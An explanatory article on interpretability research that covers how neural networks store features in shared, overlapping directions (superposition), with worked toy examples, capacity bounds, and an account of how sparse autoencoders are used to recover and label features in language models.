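# Entangled features in neural networks, and whether distributed representations can be read

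## How one weight comes to serve many categories

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. A weight, or parameter, is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody decides which weight holds which piece of knowledge, and the finished network includes no record of where each piece is stored. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, want to know whether a person can still separate that knowledge into pieces that each make sense on their own.

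### Units, vectors and directions

An activation is the value a unit takes on one input, such as a sentence or picture. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change from one input to the next. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector. A layer of three units might have the activations (0.2, 0, 1.1), which is a point in three-dimensional space, and a layer of several thousand units gives a point in several thousand dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion among the activations. A basis is a set of directions used to describe the layer's state. The obvious basis has one axis per unit, but other bases carry exactly the same information.

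Interpretability researchers mostly look for a basis made of features. A feature is a property that the network represents or uses, such as "text in French", though researchers disagree about the exact definition. They use "basis" more loosely than mathematicians do, since a feature basis may have more members than the space has dimensions.

Units in the hidden layers, those between input and output, usually apply a nonlinearity to their sum. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, it distinguishes the layer's axes from other directions in the space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis and typically reserve the word "neuron" for them. Without a nonlinearity, the axes have no special status, because one can rotate the whole space and undo the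 rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's behavior.

Both kinds of space occur in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a series of layers around a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and contain the neurons. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream has no nonlinearity of its own, so its coordinates should in theory be arbitrary, but in practice they are not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023)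 tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Hinton and colleagues still expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module.

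A local code is easy to read because the layout of the network mirrors the knowledge in it. A distributed code gives up that advantage but gains capacity. Four units that are either on or off can represent four items in a local code, yet they can take sixteen different patterns. Hinton and colleagues analyzed a subtler case, in which units encode the position of a dot in a plane. They measured accuracy by how many different codes appear as the dot moves a fixed distance. If each unit covers a small, separate zone, accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. If the zones are large and overlap, the dot switches on every unit whose zone contains it, and the combination locates the dot far more precisely than any single unit does. Accuracy is then proportional to nr, where n is the number of units and r the radius of the zones. In a space of k dimensions, it is proportional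 to nr^(k−1), so doubling the radius in six dimensions with the same number of units multiplies the accuracy by 2^5, or 32.

The features have to be sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once, because when several dots crowd into one zone, different arrangements produce the same pattern. This condition recurs in most of the later theory.

Distributed codes also generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the weights that lead out of the units active for "chimpanzee", and if the pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, the network's output for gorillas changes too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections mainly change the weights from units common to all apes, and the liking for onions comes to depend on the units that distinguish chimpanzees. With one unit per animal, none of this happens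 unless the designer adds a mechanism for it. When the items are unrelated, the same effect is harmful and is called interference.

Hinton and colleagues tested the effect of damage on a small network trained to map 20 three-letter strings onto arbitrary "meanings", each a random selection from 30 semantic units. Every string passed through a layer of 20 intermediate units, each of which was used for many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, and no word was lost entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

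A follow-up showed how extensively the words shared weights. The experimenters added noise to every connection of the intermediate units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, then retrained the network on all but a few of the words. Performance on the omitted words also improved substantially, even though the pairings were random and unrelated, because retraining had removed noise from weights that all the words used. Results from a toy network with twenty words prove little about language models, but the effect is a clean test for shared storage because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

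### Three items in four weights

A case small enough to do by hand shows the sharing in the weights themselves. Take four input units connected to one output unit, so that the whole memory consists of four weights. Three items have to go into it, each a pattern over the inputs together with the output it should produce:

- a = (1, 1, 1, 1), output 3
- b = (1, −1, 1, −1), output 1
- c = (1, 1, −1, −1), output −2

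The output for any pattern is its dot product with the weights: multiply each input by its weight and add the results. The three patterns are orthogonal, which means that the dot product of any two of them is zero. For a and b it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The dot product of each pattern with itself is 4. *Learning in PDP Models*, a handbook chapter on the networks of the 1980s, gives the classical recipe, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. Multiply each pattern by its target output, add everything up, and here divide by 4:

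w = (3a + b − 2c) / 4 = (0.5, 0, 1.5, 1)

The memory works. Pattern a gives 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 + 1 = 3, pattern b gives 0.5 − 0 + 1.5 − 1 = 1, and pattern c gives 0.5 + 0 − 1.5 − 1 = −2. Each weight is the sum of three shares, one from each item:

| | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second weight | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
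| Third weight | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth weight | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second weight is 0, so deleting it would change none of the outputs. It still holds as large a share of every item as the other weights do, but the three shares cancel. Removing item c from the memory would require changing the second weight to 0.5. Changing a single weight also cannot adjust one item alone. Adding 0.4 to the first weight, for example, moves all three outputs, to 3.4, 1.4 and −1.6. Raising only the output for b, from 1 to 2, requires changing at least two weights, for instance the first by 0.5 and the second by −0.5. The recipe would change all four, by 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.25.

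A person who knows the three patterns can read the three items off these four weights without error, but the weights alone are not enough, because other sets of items produce the same numbers. For example, the same recipe yields (0.5, 0, 1.5, 1) from a single item with the pattern (1, 0, 3, 2) and the output 7, after dividing by 14, the pattern's dot product with itself. A purely local memory with four items, one per input unit, and outputs 0.5, 0, 1.5 and 1 also produces these weights, as do countless other sets. People call the knowledge in a network implicit because reading it requires the patterns as well as the weights, and entangled because each weight combines shares of several items. With a trained network, a researcher can also record activations on real inputs, but whether such data single out one set of patterns is a separate problem.

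The example works cleanly because its patterns do not overlap. Adding a fourth item by the same recipe, with pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) and output 2, changes the outputs for a, b and c to 4, 2 and −1, and the new item gives 3 instead of 2. The handbook calls this cross-talk. A learning rule that corrects errors step by step can remove it, ending at the weights (0, 0.5, 2, 0.5), which give all four outputs exactly. However, four weights cannot meet arbitrary targets for five patterns.

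A linear memory can store more pairs if the right answer only has to score higher than every wrong one. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, studied this condition for the many-output version of the memory, a d-by-d matrix that Teuvo Kohonen built in 1972 by adding one term per stored pair. For random patterns, some matrix can store n pairs, with high probability, when d² is above 2n log n (a natural logarithm), and no matrix can when it is below. With d = 1,000, the formula gives roughly 46,000 pairs in a million weights, whereas a matrix of that size can produce arbitrary exact outputs for at most 1,000. Overlap between patterns can even be an advantage. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which random patterns stored nearly as many facts as there were parameters, while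 strictly orthogonal ones fell short of the best capacity.

Trained transformer layers seem to act as memories of this general type, according to several studies that Barnfield and colleagues cite. But transformers may also store facts in other ways. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on synthetic facts, in which each subject had one attribute for each of several relations (as a person has a birthplace and an occupation). The learned vector for a subject was approximately the sum of vectors for its attributes, and the MLP selected the attribute for the relation being queried. When the researchers froze the MLP and suitably reset the subject vectors for an entirely new set of facts, the MLP worked on them without retraining, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done. In these transformers, the sum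 of patterns is in the subject's vector rather than in the MLP's weights.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is called polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that some neurons in image classifiers cleanly match a recognisable feature, such as a curve, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. These models may well have more features than neurons, but the rarity of clean matches doesn't prove it, because a neuron can be polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

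Consider two neurons and two features, with the first feature along the axis of the first neuron and the second along the axis of the other. Both neurons are monosemantic. Now turn the two feature directions by 45 degrees, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, do in an illustration. When only the first feature is present, with value 1, the neurons read (0.71, 0.71). When only the second is present they read (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, and someone who inspects the neurons one by one will find them confusing. Nothing is lost, though. The sum of the two readings, divided by √2, gives back the first feature exactly, and the second reading minus the first, divided by √2, gives back the second. (A ReLU neuron could not output −0.71, but a constant added to both neurons gets around that.)

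If the same two neurons represent a third feature, no rotation can separate all three, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. At least two of the features must overlap, so a reading of one picks up some of the other. This arrangement is called superposition if each feature can still be read. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature to a stated accuracy. It depends on the angles between feature directions, which a rotation preserves even though it can change what every neuron responds to.

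Rotated codes and codes in superposition require different methods to read. For a rotated code, it is enough to find the right axes, and there are at most as many axes as neurons. Reading a code in superposition requires finding more directions than there are dimensions and dealing with interference. Counting polysemantic neurons doesn't show which kind of code a network uses, and a large network might well use both.

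Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations*, points out that people use "distributed" for both superposition and composition. In composition, a network represents a red square by activating one unit for "red" and another for "square". Each unit is readable, although none represents the red square by itself. Olah sets aside a third sense, a code that is merely rotated, as trivial because rotation does not change the geometry. The two main senses conflict because features that combine freely each need their own dimension, whereas superposition relies on features that seldom occur together and so can share dimensions. A network's code can therefore be thoroughly distributed and still easy to read, if the distribution is compositional.

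Researchers disagree about how much of the entanglement in a trained network comes from superposition and what anyone can do about it. One influential view is that networks pack many sparse features into shared dimensions because the gain in capacity outweighs the occasional interference. This view led to the belief that a second network can learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few readable entries. In 2026, some researchers argued instead that the neurons had been readable all along. An older philosophical argument is that there is nothing to separate, because a memory in which every weight helps store every item has no distinct parts. Other researchers look for the parts in the weights instead of the activations, by splitting the weights into components so that each input needs only a few. Others attribute the entanglement to how people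 train and build networks, and expect that different methods could prevent much of it.

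## The view that sparse features share dimensions

The idea that one vector can hold several meanings was applied to single words before whole networks. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it. "Tie" has only one vector, although it can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that each sense would have if someone had labeled every occurrence by hand. In their theory, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. If "tie" meant the garment in 60% of its occurrences and the drawn match in 40%, its vector would be close to 0.6 times the garment vector plus 0.4 times the match vector.

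To test this, they created ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both members of each pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia. They trained a vector for each made-up word and compared its direction with the predicted one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For vectors trained with GloVe, a common method, the average similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

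As with the memory of four weights, the terms can't be recovered from the sum alone. Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by requiring all words to share one set of directions. Their algorithm looked for about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space, such that each word's vector was approximately a sum of at most five. For "tie", the words nearest to the five directions concerned clothes, league seasons, drawn games, electrical wiring and opera singing. The opera direction is a mistake, as the last one or two of the five often were. Still, the method did about as well as non-native English speakers at picking a word's true senses from 20 candidates.

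A word vector is a fixed set of weights, so it is always a sum of all the word's senses. The theory of superposition describes activations as the same kind of sum, except that the terms change from one input to the next.

### Features as directions

The theory rests on the linear representation hypothesis. For an input x, let ρ₁(x), ρ₂(x) and so on up to ρ_d(x) be the values of d properties, such as "is written in French". The hypothesis holds for a layer and these properties if there are fixed directions w₁, …, w_d such that the layer's activation vector is approximately

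h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

The properties themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from their values to the activations has to be linear.

Without this hypothesis, the number of dimensions would put no clear limit on the number of features. A single number of unlimited precision can store any number of features if each has its own block of decimal places. The overlap between two features would also be undefined, because it is measured by the angle between their directions.

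Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect features to be directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a dot product, which is enough to pick out a feature that has its own direction. Unpacking decimal places would take several layers. They also point to word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Shi and colleagues cite exceptions from studies of language models, in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions. Nobody knows how common these exceptions are. Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on which properties are listed, since a layer can be linear in one list and not in another.

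Even if the hypothesis holds, features whose directions overlap may or may not remain readable. The toy model addresses that question.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to understand completely. They chose the features themselves, so they always knew the right answer. Each input is a list f of d feature values. A feature is zero most of the time, and with probability p it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than d, and then tries to restore it:

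h = Wf

output = ReLU(W'Wf + b)

Here W is a matrix with one column per feature, and the column wᵢ is that feature's direction. W' is the transpose of W, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants, one per feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of each feature multiplied by its importance Iᵢ and added up over all features and inputs:

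L = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − outputᵢ)²

Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is the sum of three terms. The first is the feature's own value times the squared length of wᵢ. The second is interference from every other active feature j, which adds its value times the dot product of wᵢ and wⱼ. The third is the constant bᵢ.

Without the ReLU, a network gains nothing by having features share dimensions. A linear network does best by keeping the m most important features, or more generally the m directions in which the data vary most. With the ReLU, suppose that one feature is active and another feature's direction makes an obtuse angle with it. The reading for the inactive feature is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is correct. A small positive reading also becomes zero if b is slightly negative, although this shrinks the true values a little. So when only one feature is active, the ReLU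 removes much of the interference. Interference causes errors mainly when several features are active at once, which is rare if the features are sparse.

### Two small cases

Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each of which is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The network can give the features opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is on, h = 1 and the readings are (1, 0). If only the second is on, h = −1 and the readings are (0, 1). If both are on, h = 0 and both readings are wrong by 1. This happens with probability p², so the expected total error is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second, the expected error is p.

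| Expected total error | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features share the dimension (2p²) | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| One feature is dropped (p) | 0.05 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.05, sharing cuts the error to a tenth, and at p = 0.5 it does not reduce it. Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, note that guessing the dropped feature's average, p, is better than always guessing 0. It lowers the error to p(1 − p), so sharing with this simple readout has a lower error only when p is below one third. The ReLU is essential in both comparisons. Each feature contributes half of the variation in h, so a linear readout can account for at most half of the variation in either feature, however sparse they are.

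In the second case, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2 before the ReLU and t, 0 and 0 after it, so recovery is exact. If all three features have the value t, the three vectors cancel and h = 0, as when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two situations.

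When two features are active, the ReLU readout is only partly accurate. If the first two both have the value 1, it gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their values. If their values are 1 and 0.4, it gives 0.8, 0 and 0, and the weaker feature is lost. The point in the plane still determines the original values, though, as long as no input has more than two active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three directions. If all three colors can be present, a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3).

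### How much overlap is unavoidable

When a network has more feature directions than dimensions, the directions must overlap by some minimum amount, however they are arranged. Suppose that d directions of length 1 lie in m dimensions, with d greater than m, and that they form the columns of a matrix W. The d-by-d matrix W'W contains all their dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and sum to d, so its eigenvalues also sum to d, because the eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal. At most m of these eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions.

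The squares of all entries of this matrix add up to the squares of its eigenvalues. With a fixed total of d, the sum of the squares is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, each d/m, and it is then m × (d/m)² = d²/m. The diagonal contributes d to this. What remains is the total squared overlap between different features, which is therefore at least

d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

For three features in a plane, the bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The 120-degree arrangement has six ordered pairs, each with a squared overlap of 1/4, for a total of 1.5, so no arrangement can have a lower total.

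Dividing the bound by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives a minimum for the average squared overlap, and at least one pair must reach the average. The largest overlap in absolute value is therefore at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), a result known as the Welch bound. In 1,000 dimensions, this minimum barely grows with the number of features, from 0.030 for 10,000 features to 0.032 for a million. The number of features active together is what limits a network, because their small contributions add up. For the toy model's readout with on-or-off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that well-spread directions make it possible to identify which features are on for nearly all random combinations of up to about m/log d features, ignoring constant factors. Their guarantees for every possible combination hold only up to about √m features.

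These bounds describe the whole set of directions. To describe a single feature's share of the space, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, and it falls as others overlap with it. A dropped feature has capacity 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so one can think of Cᵢ as the fraction of a dimension that belongs to feature i. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name of dimensionality. In their trained networks, it clustered at a few fractions that correspond to simple shapes:

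| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dot products with the other features | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 2/5 |

For the triangle, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A larger space can contain many such shapes at right angles to one another, and features in different shapes do not interfere. Capacity measures only geometry, so a high capacity is not evidence that the network uses the feature.

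### What training does

The calculations show which arrangements are possible, but not whether training finds them. In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active 20% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 10%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

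Each feature ends up with its own dimension, a share of one, or nothing. To see what decides which, the researchers went back to two features and one dimension, and varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The more important feature takes the dimension if the features are dense, but they share it if they are sparse and of similar importance. The change is abrupt because the best arrangement switches at the point where the losses of the competing arrangements cross. The researchers call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water. Similar jumps occur between shapes. In a pentagon of equally important features, making one about 2.5 times rarer than the others caused the best arrangement to switch to two opposite pairs, which leaves out the rare feature.

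Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, for a network without the constants b, and found an outcome missing from the original diagram. When both features are important and not very sparse, their directions can coincide, with a weight of about 0.71 each. The output for each feature is the average of the two, so the features can't be told apart. Two features can therefore share a dimension without being in superposition.

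Features can also overlap because the network was trained too little. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a repetition of the experiment with 20 dimensions. In one setting there were also 20 features, so each could have had its own dimension, yet at 99% sparsity about 82% of them appeared to overlap. Features this sparse are almost never active, so the network had too few chances to learn to separate them. Overlap between rare features therefore does not by itself show that the network had too few dimensions. When there were more features than dimensions, sharing began at lower sparsity as the number of features per dimension rose.

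Scherlis and colleagues derived a precise condition for sharing in a different toy model. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of the squares of many features, with importance vᵢ as the weight of feature i, using fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a mixture of features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected error is

(k − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

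where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first term is the cost of giving features the wrong weight, and the second is the cost of interference. The number k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. At k = 3 the two terms have equal weight. Above 3, misrepresenting a feature costs relatively more than interference does, and it pays to give some features a fraction of a dimension. At 3 or below, the best solution gives whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the rest.

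A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then uniformly distributed around zero, has kurtosis k = 9/(5p), so features start to share dimensions when p falls below 0.6. In the best solution, features with importance above some value λ get their own dimension, and those with importance between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share. At p = 0.3 the kurtosis is 6, and features share if their importance is between 0.4λ and λ. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 36, and the range extends down to about 0.06λ. In both toy models, sparser features share more, but the threshold depends on the task and the distribution of the values.

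The two models also differ in their geometry, which affects how easily a network can be read. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, features often form small separate groups, so with suitable axes, each axis mixes only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, and every axis mixes many of them for any choice of axes.

### When features occur together

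Most of these results assume that features occur independently, which is unrealistic for language, where "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Elhage and colleagues tested small sets of features that always or never occurred together. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, where they could not interfere with each other. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there were enough dimensions and similar directions if there were not. When dimensions were very scarce, they merged into one.

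Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the same kind of network on real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as prepositions, and represented each passage as a list of ones and zeros showing which of those words it contained. The network had to compress each list into a few hundred or a thousand dimensions and then reconstruct it. The features were known, as in the earlier toy model, but their correlations came from the text.

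In this network, interference often helped. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. When one of these words appeared alone, the network barely reconstructed it. But in real passages, the network accounted for more than half of the variation in these words, because related words moved the reading toward the correct value. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false reading of "Beatles".

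This arrangement also reduces the penalty from weight decay, which many networks use in training to discourage large weights. If each of d features has a direction of length 1 and the ReLU filters out the interference, the squared weights add up to about d. If the network instead keeps only the m directions in which the data vary most, they add up to m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth as much. As expected, related words formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

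The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighboring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear readout accounted for 98% of their variation, although no month was at right angles to all the others. But in the network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout accounted for at least half of the variation in only the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout to reach that level.

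Helpful interference makes the network harder to read accurately. The reading for "Beatles" partly reflects the rest of the passage, so it will mislead on text where the usual associations do not hold.

Other researchers have found clusters of related features and circles of months in real language models, so these results bring the theory closer to practice. But a circle can have another cause. Networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock also arrange them in a circle, although no two numbers occur together more often than others. Such a network calculates with the sine and cosine of an angle, which form a circle when plotted. Prieto and colleagues showed a similar effect in a network trained to give the compass direction from one American city to another. It learned the cities' coordinates, which look like a map when plotted. When the researchers removed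 everything except the coordinates from the city vectors, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. The two coordinates each have their own dimension, so the map involves no superposition.

### From toy models to trained networks

The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition without anyone designing it, and they identify conditions that favor it. Language plausibly meets those conditions. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people as obscure as some members of the research team, even though far fewer than one word in a million refers to any given one of them. If a network gave each of very many such rare features its own dimension, most of its capacity would be idle most of the time.

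The theory also accounts for several observations about real networks. The compressed layer of the basic toy model has no nonlinearity, and so no neurons in the strict sense, so the researchers built a version with ten features and a ReLU on each of five middle units. When features were dense, each neuron responded to only one feature. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons responded to one feature and others to several, and when features were very sparse, every neuron responded to several. Real layers also contain both kinds of neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the proportion of mixed neurons rises in the later layers, where one would expect features to be more specific and therefore rarer. But the theory explains these observations after the fact, and mixed neurons can have other causes. The version with neurons was also hard to train, and each published solution was the best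 of 1,000 attempts.

Measurements on full-size models are harder to interpret. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examines the last matrix of several language models, which has one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between rows falls roughly as 1/m as the width m grows. The lower bound on overlap is also about 1/m per pair when features greatly outnumber dimensions, so the vocabulary seems to be spread out fairly evenly. But directions chosen at random would have the same average, and some rows must overlap whenever the vocabulary is larger than the width. The measurement is therefore consistent with the theory but does not show that training packs the features inside these models efficiently.

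The most important difference between the toy model and a trained language model is that the toy model's designers choose its features. They also decide how often each feature occurs and how much it matters, so they can check every reading of the model against what they put in. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. Elhage and colleagues treated a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they conceded that this is slightly circular. They expected real networks to show superposition, with some neurons responding to one feature and others to several, but were much less sure that the triangles and pentagons would carry over. If they are right about superposition, reading a real network requires finding its feature directions from the activations alone.

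## The view that a learned dictionary can separate the features

Vision researchers had already worked on a similar problem. In the primary visual cortex of mammals, neurons known as simple cells respond to edges of a particular position, orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tried to explain this from the statistics of natural images. Their program learned a set of small patterns under two requirements. A weighted sum of the patterns had to rebuild each piece of an image, and only a few patterns could be active at once. The learned patterns resembled the edges that simple cells respond to, although neither requirement involved edges. Researchers call such a learned set a dictionary. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied overcomplete dictionaries,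 which have more entries than the input has dimensions.

If the theory of superposition is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a much larger fixed set, as this method assumes. An overcomplete dictionary learned from enough activations should then contain the network's features. Two groups tested this on language models in 2023, and their results quickly led to many further studies.

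### How a sparse autoencoder works

The problem is solvable only because the features are sparse. The three directions at 120 degrees in the toy model cancel when added together, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves the point in the plane unchanged. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) give the same point. The first set of values adds up to 1 and the second to 2.5, so choosing the smallest total gives the description with one active feature.

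Finding the sparsest description exactly, with thousands of directions to choose from, is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) instead used an approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can learn from billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as powerful as one.

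An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, whose units are called latents. For an activation vector x, it computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

The first line is the encoder. Latent i has its own vector eᵢ and constant aᵢ, and it is active if the dot product is large enough. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector as a constant b plus a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the value of its latent. These directions are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

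L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, makes every active latent costly, and λ sets how costly. Without the length |dᵢ| in the penalty, the SAE could avoid it by making the latents tiny and the directions long. Nothing in the loss concerns meaning, or what the network later does with the activations.

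The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose one latent with a direction of length 1 should have the value 1. If it has the value c, the loss is (1 − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the latent is 0.9, so the reconstruction is too small even when the direction is perfect.

Later variants mostly fix this shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, without a sparsity penalty that would shrink the values it keeps. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, outputting zero below it and passing the value unchanged above it. If −0.3 is added to its input, an ordinary ReLU turns 0.2 into 0 but also reduces 1 to 0.7, while a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 turns 0.2 into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged.

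### Labeling and testing a latent

Training produces thousands of numbered but unnamed directions, or latents. To label one, researchers read the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. When there are many latents, a language model does this instead. It writes a description from some of the texts, then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on others. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five latents of one dictionary as an unselected sample. The description "words beginning with w" scored 0.55, but "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it was no help in predicting the latent's activity.

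A label based on the strongest examples can be misleading, because a unit that responds to several features may seem to respond to only one when it is most active. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested a few latents more extensively. They used a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent seemed to detect Arabic script, which is easy to check because the characters have their own Unicode range.

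Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. The latent missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", but another latent was active there. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron that matched the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

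The effect on predictions is the most informative of these results, because an SAE could pick up regularities in the text that the network never uses. The SAE's training doesn't use anything downstream of the activations, so an effect on the output that fits a feature's label is independent evidence for that label.

### Latents against neurons

The Arabic latent was hand-picked, so Bricken and colleagues also scored a random sample. One of them rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, across the whole range of activation instead of only at the peak. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The sample had only 162 latents and neurons in all, but automated scoring gave a similar result.

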